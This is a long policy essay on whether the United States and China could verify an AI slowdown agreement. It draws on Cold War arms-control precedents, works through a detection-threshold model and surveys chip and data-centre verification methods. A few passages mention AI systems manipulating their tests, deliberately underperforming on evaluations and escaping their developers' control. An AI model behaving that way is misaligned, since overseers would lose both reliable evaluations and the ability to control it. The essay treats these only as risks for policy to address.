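In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with uranium mines, and its inspectors could enter any country. No government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

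Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any they had within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. Each government would punish violators on its own territory, and there would be no international inspectors.

In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, and spies inside the American project were helping it. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test within days.

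Soviet diplomacy over the Baruch Plan is the hawks' best precedent for a trailing power that campaigns for restraint while it catches up. But Moscow did not break a promise, because the two sides never reached an agreement. It also had good-faith reasons to reject the plan, which would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb and let foreigners inspect a country that relied on secrecy for its defence. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way.

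The episode is poor evidence that Stalin was unafraid of atomic weapons. He had good reason to fear American ones, and that fear made him want his own. A Chinese leader who came to believe in superintelligence could react the same way.

Inspections remained an obstacle to arms control for decades. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Inspectors could help tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. When they agreed on limits to nuclear forces in the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other means that did not require entering each other's territory (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025).

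### The germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspection system. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme in 1969, so it had little to lose if the treaty failed.

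Moscow helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug developer but secretly worked on weapons. At its height, the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet scientists also feared they had fallen behind the West in genetics.

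In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The outside world learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

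Hawks can fairly call the Biological Weapons Convention a worst case. The Soviet government signed a complete ban, violated it for about two decades and lied about doing so even after its own citizens had died. This is an awkward precedent for Scher, who included the convention in his list. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the convention still functions essentially as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

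The case also bears on the minimum agreement that Amodei suggested, a promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons. This would largely repeat a promise that China made when it joined the convention in 1984. CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* considers even a general commitment by the American, Chinese and Russian presidents unlikely for now. Without a way to check compliance, such a commitment would have the same weakness as the convention.

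The Sverdlovsk leak is also a reason to doubt that an accident would make a government more careful. After anthrax leaked from its own weapons program, the Soviet Union covered up the leak and moved production to a plant in Kazakhstan. But the outbreak killed dozens of people and did not threaten the Soviet Communist Party's rule. An AI system that seemed able to take power from the Chinese Communist Party might frighten its leaders much more.

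### The radar in Siberia

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited defences against long-range missiles, because a country that felt safe behind such defences might be more willing to strike first. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edges of its territory, facing outwards, since a large radar deep inside the country might also help to guide interceptors.

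In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The Soviet government let American congressmen visit in 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty and said the country's leaders had not known the whole truth at first.

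The radar closed a gap in Soviet warning of missiles launched from submarines in the Pacific. A legal site farther north-east would have been harder and more expensive to build on. So the breach arose partly from fear of nuclear war, the danger the treaty was supposed to reduce.

Moscow also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain, which Washington defended as improvements to existing ones. The Krasnoyarsk breach was clearer. It was also hard to hide, and the Soviet Union never finished the radar. But Moscow took six years after the photograph to confess, which might be far too long to wait for an admission about a powerful AI system.

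### Inspectors at the factory gate

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded with American missiles, including the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders feared could strike their country within about ten minutes. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

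By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls this verification "extremely intrusive". The United States had first demanded even wider access, including to undeclared sites. It dropped that demand when Moscow seemed ready to agree, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites.

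Advocates can point to a closed and hostile government that, under the INF Treaty, accepted foreign inspectors and destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But in 1990 Washington learned that Moscow had supplied banned SS-23 missiles to three of its allies without mentioning it during the negotiations. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

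Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, not technical. The INF Treaty fits their view, since Gorbachev accepted inspections that his predecessors had rejected as spying. Hawks can reply that the treaty depended on Gorbachev, so it is weak evidence of what Xi would accept.

### Fear of one danger and cheating on another

General Adrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner, described a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. They then asked him to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich said Brezhnev was visibly shaken and kept asking whether it was really only an exercise. That same year, Brezhnev's government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, both of which it later violated.

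Brezhnev seems to have sincerely feared nuclear war, but he apparently did not think that secret anthrax weapons made it more likely. Soviet leaders would have been about equally likely to build Biopreparat whether or not they feared nuclear war, so the programme is almost no evidence of whether they did. It is much better evidence of how they acted when they had promised to give up something they wanted and nobody was checking.

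The most useful comparison comes from the late 1980s, because Gorbachev was in charge in both cases. His government destroyed missiles in front of American inspectors while it ran the germ weapons programme. In 1990, after Pasechnik's defection, it told the American and British governments that it had no such programme. Gorbachev's character and ideology cannot explain why his government behaved so differently under the two treaties.

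Inspections may not explain the difference between these two cases, though advocates of a verified AI agreement often conclude that they do. Governments choose which limits to open to inspectors, and Gorbachev may have accepted missile inspections because he had already decided he could do without the missiles. If so, inspections reassured the Americans that he was complying but did not make him comply. The cases cannot show how far the risk of detection can restrain a government that wants to cheat.

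An AI limit could resemble either treaty. If Chinese leaders thought any superintelligence would threaten them, even one of their own, they would see a secret Chinese programme as a danger to China. If they thought only an American one was dangerous, a secret Chinese programme would look like a sensible precaution, as Biopreparat did to Alibek. A general statement that AI must remain under human control is compatible with both beliefs.

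The physical evidence for AI would also fall between the two cases. Daley cites research that contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but it can serve businesses, scientists and an army. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar lesson one scholar drew from the INF Treaty, that verification depends on being able to distinguish permitted systems from forbidden ones.

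### Where China differs from the Soviet Union

The Soviet economy was largely cut off from America's, while China and the United States trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. When Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Moscow bought much of what it needed elsewhere. Washington could hurt China far more, which is why Salib sees trade as a source of pressure for an AI deal. But China can hurt the United States too. In 2025 its limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, helped push Washington into a trade truce. Because the two countries trade so much, either could punish the other more severely for cheating on a deal, but would also harm its own economy more by doing so.

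Soviet weapons came from state institutes and factories, while China's most advanced AI comes mainly from companies. These companies probably find it harder to keep secrets, because they publish papers, compete for staff and talk to investors. Chinese leaders may also know less about what happens inside their labs than Soviet leaders knew about their weapons programmes. If Shevardnadze was right that his colleagues did not at first know the truth about a giant state-built radar, Beijing could easily miss a training run at a private company and give a false assurance in good faith.

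Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of a few companies decide whether to release powerful AI models, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent step. Nobody can count or recall the copies of an open-weight model, whereas inspectors could count the missiles that remained after the INF Treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would fail if neither could control its own companies, though Beijing has more experience with this than Washington.

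AI is also advancing faster than missile technology did. The INF talks took about six years, with a long break after the Soviet delegation walked out. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's observation that "the world has built verification regimes for other complex technologies", but warns that time is working against anyone trying to build one for AI.

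The least encouraging difference from the Soviet case is political. American advocates of cooperation cite Gorbachev as the kind of partner they hope to find in Beijing, but Xi sees him mainly as a warning. In a December 2012 speech that later leaked, Xi asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. Because he blames the collapse on political weakness, Xi may be reluctant to open China to foreign inspectors as Gorbachev opened the Soviet Union, even though missile inspections contributed very little to the collapse.

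### China's own nuclear record

China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years as a way to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, then joined it in March 1992. The treaty let China keep its own weapons, so the main new restriction was on helping other countries get them. China had previously given extensive help to Pakistan's bomb program.

The first serious test came in the mid-1990s, when a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets, parts for uranium centrifuges, to a Pakistani laboratory closed to international inspectors. After American intelligence discovered the sale, China promised in May 1996 not to assist such facilities again. Washington decided against sanctions, partly because it had no proof that China's leaders had known about the sale. China tightened its export rules over the following years, though American officials continued to complain about its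 missile technology exports. Outside pressure seems to have improved China's behaviour without making it fully reliable.

China says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since July 1996, shortly before it signed the test-ban treaty, which it has not ratified. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the treaty's sensors said they had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time. The sensors can miss very small explosions, so their data does not rule out a test, but Washington has not published enough evidence to establish that one took place.

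Since China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, foreign inspectors have made hundreds of visits to its chemical plants and other sites. This weakens the claim that the Party would never allow foreign inspections of a sensitive industry. However, these visits are mostly routine checks of places that China has declared. A search for a hidden data centre would be more like the "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites that the convention also allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that no country has ever used these.

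The nuclear build-up worries hawks more than anything else in China's record. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expects over 1,000 by 2030. China did not announce this expansion, and in 2021 American researchers found hundreds of new missile silos by studying commercial satellite images. Beijing says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires, but in July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan. Perry World House notes that a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 underlined the continuing uncertainty about why the arsenal is growing.

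China may be building a much larger nuclear arsenal to dominate its neighbours or to counter American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. The build-up did not break any limit on the number of warheads, because China has never accepted one. The non-proliferation treaty requires its members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. China has done little of that lately, but the United States and Russia let the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expire in February 2026.

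China also gives up diplomatic positions without announcing it. The Arms Control Association noted that a recent Chinese white paper on arms control left out Beijing's earlier support for removing nuclear weapons from the Korean peninsula. In the same paper, Beijing accused Australia, Britain and the United States of undermining the non-proliferation treaty with their submarine deal.

China's nuclear record looks little like the Soviet record that Dodge and Hochberg describe. The ring magnets count against China and the accusation about the 2020 test is unresolved, but nothing publicly known about China's nuclear conduct under treaties compares with Biopreparat. Beijing has more often protected its freedom to build weapons by refusing to sign limits than by signing and cheating. Hawks may therefore be worrying about the wrong stage of an AI agreement, since getting China to accept any limit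 on its own labs could be harder than getting it to comply.

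## Whether verification makes sincerity irrelevant

If each government could check what the other's AI labs were doing, it might not need to know whether the other was frightened. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a government can rationally restrain itself only if it is confident the other side is constrained too, and that this confidence can come from checks instead of trust. Shlomit Wagman is a Harvard fellow who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that both governments do better by complying.

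Wagman wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs and on what they would slow or pause when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. Her signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and AI getting better at manipulating its tests. Outsiders might notice another of them, an unusual increase in computing power, but they would need access to the labs to see most of the rest.

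### When cheating pays

A simple model shows how far checks can replace sincerity. Let *R* be the value to a government of mutual restraint, *T* the value of cheating undetected while the other side complies, *P* the value of cheating and getting caught, and *p* the chance of detection. The average value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*T* + *pP*, so the government keeps the deal if

*R* ≥ (1 − *p*)*T* + *pP*.

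When *T* is larger than *P*, this is the same as *p* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*). The numbers in the table are invented.

| Government | *R* | *T* | *P* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly worried | 2 | 5 | 0 | 60% |
| More fearful | 3 | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| Afraid of its own secret project | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Mildly worried, but caught late | 2 | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Mildly worried, facing a heavy penalty | 2 | 5 | −5 | 30% |

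The more fearful government values mutual restraint more, because restraint makes a disaster less likely. It also values a secret project less, because its own AI might escape. It therefore complies at less than half the detection rate that the mildly worried government requires. If *T* is no greater than *R*, a government complies even with no chance of detection. So sincerity still matters when there is verification, though more of one can make up for less of the other.

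Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In this model, that is true without inspections only if the payoff from defecting while the other side holds back (*T*) is no greater than the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*). This is a strong assumption, since leaders might fear only the other side's superintelligence. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, are also valuable to armies and spies. These uses keep *T* high even for a government that worries about losing control.

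Detection also has to come early. If inspectors catch a cheater only after it has gained most of the advantage it wanted, *P* rises towards *T*, and once *P* is above *R* even certain detection will not deter it. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that they have found it is above 25% after six months and above 60% after 18. These inspections would deter the more fearful government from a six-month project, but would deter the mildly worried one only from a project that took 18 months. A cheater may not need that long if AI has begun to speed up its own development.

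Early detection also protects the side that complies. In the earlier example, a Chinese government that preferred a joint halt had to be more than 75% sure the Americans would stop too, mainly because it assigned a value of −10 to stopping while they secretly continued. If inspectors always caught the Americans soon enough to limit that loss to −2, the threshold would fall to 50%.

The model applies equally to Washington, which may be less worried than Beijing, given Trump's opposition to slowing down. If both countries accept the same inspections, they must be strong enough to deter whichever government is less afraid. Evidence that Xi fears AI would then do little to reduce the inspections a deal requires, unless American leaders feared it too.

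### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to determine whether a country had described its known data centres honestly and whether it had undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, examines how they could do both for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
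|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers' production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now | Smuggling and false records |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Usable now | Cannot show what the chips are doing |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has computed | Needs much more research | Each side may distrust the other's chips |
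| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a data centre is doing what its owner declared | Needs research and mass production | Leaves room for error |
| Inspectors inside labs | Training runs and research projects | Usable now if governments agree | Exposes secrets |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Almost any violation | Close to ready | Depends on staff loyalty |
| Spying | Almost any violation | In use now | Hard to prove to others |

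The technical methods compare what a company says with physical evidence. A power sensor can show whether a data centre is using more electricity than its declared work should need. Inspectors can rerun random parts of a training run on trusted chips to see whether the results match the company's, although a company might find ways to fake the records. Devices that sample the data passing between chips provide another check.

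Installing all this would take time. According to the RAND working paper, precise monitoring might need a sensor for every AI chip, or millions of devices. Governments could use one per server rack if they accepted larger errors. Features built into the chips could eventually be more precise, but many existing chips may not be secure enough. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

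Political distrust may also hinder verification features built into chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Presumably Beijing would distrust an American chip designed to report on its users, and Washington would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one.

A cap on each country's total computing power would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors would need to count chips and look for hidden ones but not know what the chips were doing. A ban on AI that improves itself would be much harder to check, since a company could use the same chips to serve customers in the morning and do forbidden research in the afternoon.

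### How ready the methods are

Researchers disagree about whether two rivals could verify a slowdown today, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much access governments would allow. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but physical inspections could often take their place. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years. One of their schemes would use monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing secrets.

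The RAND working paper is more cautious about the technology. It concludes that a determined government could probably get around the devices until researchers make substantial progress, but that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation. Singer still called the science of verification "nascent" in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (September 2026).

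AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes the opposite view and proposes "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to the companies' messages, code and records of computer use. Most AI companies already log their experiments and record what employees do on their screens, according to the article, so they could give inspectors access to existing systems. The inspectors could use AI to search the records for violations. They could also check compliance with limits on how long AI agents work unsupervised, or on training that makes a finished model more capable.

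Whole-lab inspection makes a good case that verification is worth pursuing even without perfect sensors. Inspectors who can question engineers and read the code do not have to infer what a data centre is doing from its electricity use. But the article overstates its case in calling the method robust. A government that wanted to cheat would move some engineers and chips out of the inspected labs, so the arrangement depends on finding undeclared projects.

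AI Frontiers proposes auditing the main chip suppliers, comparing their sales with the chips that companies declare, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for chips that are unaccounted for. This should work best for chips from the few companies that supply most of the world. It would be less reliable for chips that China makes itself, because Beijing would have more influence over the records and would have to let foreigners into its factories. As China makes more of its own chips, chip counts will depend more on its cooperation.

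The accounts would also start with gaps, some caused by American failures. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres as ways around American controls. In November 2026 Washington blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. If American officials have trouble tracking chips they already restrict, international inspectors could not simply adopt their figures.

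### What would escape detection

The size of a secret project largely determines how easy it is to find. Including cooling and other equipment, an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 would use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. It would be hard to hide from anyone with access to electricity data. A cluster of 1,000 would use 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary factory.

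Better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a project that needed 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years. A cap on chips would gradually stop working unless the two governments kept lowering it. They could ban research into better algorithms, but a new algorithm may leave no more physical evidence than a few pages of code. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on informants and spies to find it.

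Existing models are also hard to track because a company can copy a trained model onto a few disks. Improving an existing model may take far less computing power than training it did, so a cheater could start with a published or stolen one. Weapons that use AI are hard to check too, since few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones. Harack and colleagues think that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, including weapons, face severe political obstacles.

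The United States would probably be easier to monitor than China. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2026 calling for tools to pace AI development, and American labs leak a lot. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could expect prosecution as a spy, as could an American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified one. But an American government that cheated would also have to worry about newspapers and Congress. The RAND paper suggests giving employees regular private contact with inspectors, which both countries would have to make legal.

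### Enforcing a deal through trade

Salib and Simon Goldstein propose backing a pacing deal with a threat to throttle trade. Such a threat can partly replace inspections. In the model, a trade penalty lowers *P*. If it changes *P* from 0 to −5, deterring the mildly worried government takes a 30% chance of detection instead of 60%. The threat may be even more useful before there is a deal, since no inspector has to prove that Beijing has refused to sign.

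After Beijing signed, Washington would still have to detect a violation before it could punish one, and Beijing would have to believe that the punishment would follow. If Chinese leaders thought Washington would impose the penalty only half the time, the average value of getting caught would be −2.5, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating would rise to 40%.

Chinese leaders have reasons to doubt American threats. In August 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and by December it had approved sales of the more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment saw no sign that Trump had received anything from China for the H200 decision. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes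 the change to American fear of trade disruption. That fear was reasonable after China restricted rare earths, but it means Beijing can also use trade to resist a deal.

Washington took a harder line with its November 2026 limits on rented chips, but Rhodium Group still expects a "muddled path", partly because it thinks concern about Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from fully committing to strict controls.

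Threatening to withhold chips may also become less effective. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Beijing has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and fill the gaps with foreign chips. Rhodium Group estimates that, under strict enforcement of American export controls, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2030 if China's chip production grew slowly, but only five times as much if it grew quickly. Washington could threaten to cut other trade, but that would hurt more American businesses and be harder to sustain.

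A trade penalty would be least effective when AI was most dangerous. Suppose leaders thought a secret superintelligence would be worth 50 to them instead of 5. Even with the −5 penalty, it would take an 87% chance of detection to deter them. No loss of exports is likely to stop a government that expects to dominate the world, or that thinks its rival is about to. Trade is a more plausible way to enforce limits on today's AI, when neither country expects one violation to decide which of them dominates.

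Salib and Goldstein want Washington to make the threat, but a mutual deal also needs something to deter American cheating. China could restrict rare earths again, but it would need to convince Washington that it would accept the losses to itself. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes involving more countries, ideally through a group such as the G20. Independent experts would assess companies and governments. Those that complied would gain access to markets, and those that did not would face rising costs. She bases this on FATF, whose blacklist has included countries such as Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Other governments can shut these countries out at little cost to themselves, but few would want to do the same to the United States or China.

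### Letting inspectors in

A government has to accept inspections before they can deter it, and its willingness to accept them depends partly on how much it fears AI. A government that thought the danger remote would see little reason to let a rival read its companies' code. Accepting inspections would therefore be a credible sign of concern, though a government might also accept them because of trade threats or because it hoped to learn more than it revealed.

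China might well learn more from inspections than the United States, because a Chinese inspector in a leading American lab could see methods that Chinese labs have not discovered, while an American in a Chinese lab would often see methods that American labs already know. AI Frontiers replies that trade secrets leak anyway, through hacking and employees who change jobs. Such leaks do make secrecy less valuable today, but a spy who steals some files learns less than an inspector who reads the company's messages every day. American companies trying to improve their security would be unlikely to accept AI Frontiers' argument.

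Washington might therefore be the one to refuse. Amodei wants both verification and a continued American lead, but the most reliable form of verification available now could put that lead at risk. Tools that show an inspector only whether a company has complied would ease the conflict between these goals, but they are among the methods that need the most work. A government that wanted a deal in a few years would therefore be funding that research now.

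The Party has a different reason to refuse, because foreign inspectors inside Chinese companies would learn about more than AI, including perhaps how the companies help with censorship and surveillance. This objection could be an excuse, but a government that sincerely feared catastrophic AI risk could also hold it. A useful test of sincerity would be whether Beijing proposed a less intrusive method or simply said no.

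### Policing one's own labs

In the model, each country is a single decision-maker, but a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, or with the help of officials who wanted it to succeed. Foreign inspectors could not search every building in China or the United States, so they would need the national authorities to investigate suspicious purchases, protect informants and punish companies that broke the rules. A government that cared little about the danger could do all this badly without formally breaking its word.

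A clean-air campaign that began in 2013 shows how a national policy in China can fail locally. Some local governments in northern provinces under-reported emissions and tampered with monitoring to protect their industries. Their behaviour improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. An official whose city hosts a famous AI lab would have similar reasons to protect it. Beijing can overrule such officials when it cares enough, so compliance would still depend partly on how much it cares.

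Washington faces different obstacles. Its AI accord of autumn 2026 relies on companies to regulate themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal supervision. Leicht and Singer reported in September that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time, and that one major developer's refusal to join could leave almost as much risk as before.

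The Megaspeed case would give Beijing a specific reason to doubt US enforcement. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agency responsible, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others. If Washington hesitated to enforce controls that served its own aim of holding back China, a Chinese official could reasonably ask how firmly it would enforce a rule that restricted American companies.

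### Responding to ambiguous evidence

Evidence of a secret data centre will usually be ambiguous. Inspectors might find a warehouse that uses too much electricity, or an engineer whose story doesn't quite fit the records. How a government interprets such evidence depends on what it already believes about the other side.

Suppose unexplained electricity use has a 60% chance of appearing if China is cheating and a 15% chance if it is not. An American official who had put the chance of cheating at 10% would raise it to about 31% and might ask for an explanation. One who had put it at 40% would raise it to about 73% and might want to abandon the deal. The officials have the same evidence but disagree about Beijing's sincerity, so the argument between hawks and cooperation advocates would continue after an agreement was signed. Chinese officials would have the same argument whenever something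 looked odd at an American lab.

The RAND working paper suggests responding in stages. The side with doubts would first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or staff in question more closely, and then ask for more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the other side switch off some of its data centres during the investigation. It could also impose partial penalties to stop the other side cheating through a series of small, ambiguous violations.

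These steps make sincerity easier to judge because they require the suspected government to act. A government that feared a catastrophe would have a strong reason to open the warehouse and preserve the agreement. An innocent government might still refuse if the warehouse contained military secrets, so refusal would not prove cheating.

Wagman's warning signs would cause similar disputes. Governments could measure computing power fairly objectively, but they would have to judge whether a dangerous ability was growing faster than the safeguards, and a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. When the evidence was unclear, a frightened government would want to pause, while one that had signed under pressure would ask for more proof.

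Even clear evidence of compliance would not be enough to keep a government in a deal it no longer wanted. Washington left the Iran nuclear deal despite favourable reports from inspectors, and Chinese negotiators would probably remember that when Americans told them verification could replace trust.

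## Which observations would change each side's view

Verification can't help until Washington and Beijing have made commitments to verify, so until then outsiders have to infer from China's conduct what its leaders would accept. Hawks and cooperation advocates could narrow their disagreement by saying in advance what conduct they expect, but few have done so.

### What people have said would change their minds

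The clearest published test comes from China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, who in June 2025 called that July's World AI Conference an "early litmus test" for China's new AI safety association. They asked how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were mixed. Premier Li Qiang gave safety one of the 13 points in his action plan, and companies renewed their voluntary pledges without DeepSeek. The specialists had not said how much engagement would count as serious, so an advocate could call this a pass and a hawk a failure.

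Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, and he expects a long technical conversation to show whether they have thought about a risk. The ChinaTalk contributor who wanted to judge Beijing by its actions was waiting for the oversight system the Third Plenum had called for.

Hawks have mostly said what would make them support a policy, not what would change their minds about Beijing. Amodei would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, but he could do that without trusting Beijing. In November he wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition does not depend on China, even though the same sentence says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Aschenbrenner, Dodge and Hochberg do not appear to have named any Chinese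 action that would persuade them that Beijing was sincere.

Cooperation advocates have been no clearer about what would change their view. MIRI lists promising signals without describing what a discouraging one would look like. Tegmark and Krueger do not seem to have said what Chinese conduct would make them give up on a joint halt.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that Chinese leaders would not be so relaxed about America having AI one or two years ahead of theirs if they expected superintelligence. If he is right, a sudden scramble for computing power would be good evidence that they had come to expect it. But it would also disappoint anyone who hoped that expecting superintelligence would lead them to show restraint.

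On the related question of whether China is "AGI-pilled", Thompson reports that several experts who had insisted it was not are becoming less certain. He cites the leaked DeepSeek transcript and a growing number of Chinese papers on "L5" AI, which could manage its own self-improvement without human intervention. Both are evidence of what Chinese labs want to build, but no comparable leak has shown what members of the Politburo fear.

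### What each hypothesis predicts

Most of the dispute is over whether Chinese leaders fear catastrophic AI risk enough to accept binding limits on their own labs, are sincerely concerned but care more about growth and power, or express concern as a tactic.

A government that would accept limits but expects Washington to cheat belongs under the first hypothesis, because better verification could persuade it to sign. Many specialists suspect that China's leaders have never seriously weighed the danger. If so, they would behave much like the tactical government until something frightened them.

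| Observation | Sincere and willing to be bound | Sincere but outranked | Tactical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing blocks a release over catastrophic capability | Accepts a real commercial loss and explains the danger | Acts only when the danger to China is obvious | Keeps the model for its own agencies |
| Regulators require tests for loss of control | A failed test can stop training or internal use | A failed test causes a short delay | Tests stay voluntary, or nobody enforces them |
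| Officials sent to AI talks | Model testers, and security officials who can make commitments | Model testers without authority | Diplomats who mainly discuss chips |
| A request for mutual inspection | Accepts, or proposes a less intrusive method | Allows chip counts at most | Refuses and proposes nothing else |
| Texts meant only for cadres (Party officials) | Warn of catastrophe and put safety ahead of growth | Warn of catastrophe but keep the growth targets | Warn less than texts for foreigners do |
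| Money for safety research | Grows faster than spending on more capable AI | Grows, but more slowly | Pays mostly for conferences and content control |
| A serious incident in a Chinese lab | Tells other governments and halts similar work | Fixes the fault quietly and resumes | Hides it or blames foreigners |
| A secret state programme to build the most powerful AI | Unlikely once a deal is in force | Possible even under a deal | Likely whenever it seems useful |
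| China takes the lead in AI | Still asks for limits, which now bind China most | Asks less often | Drops the subject |

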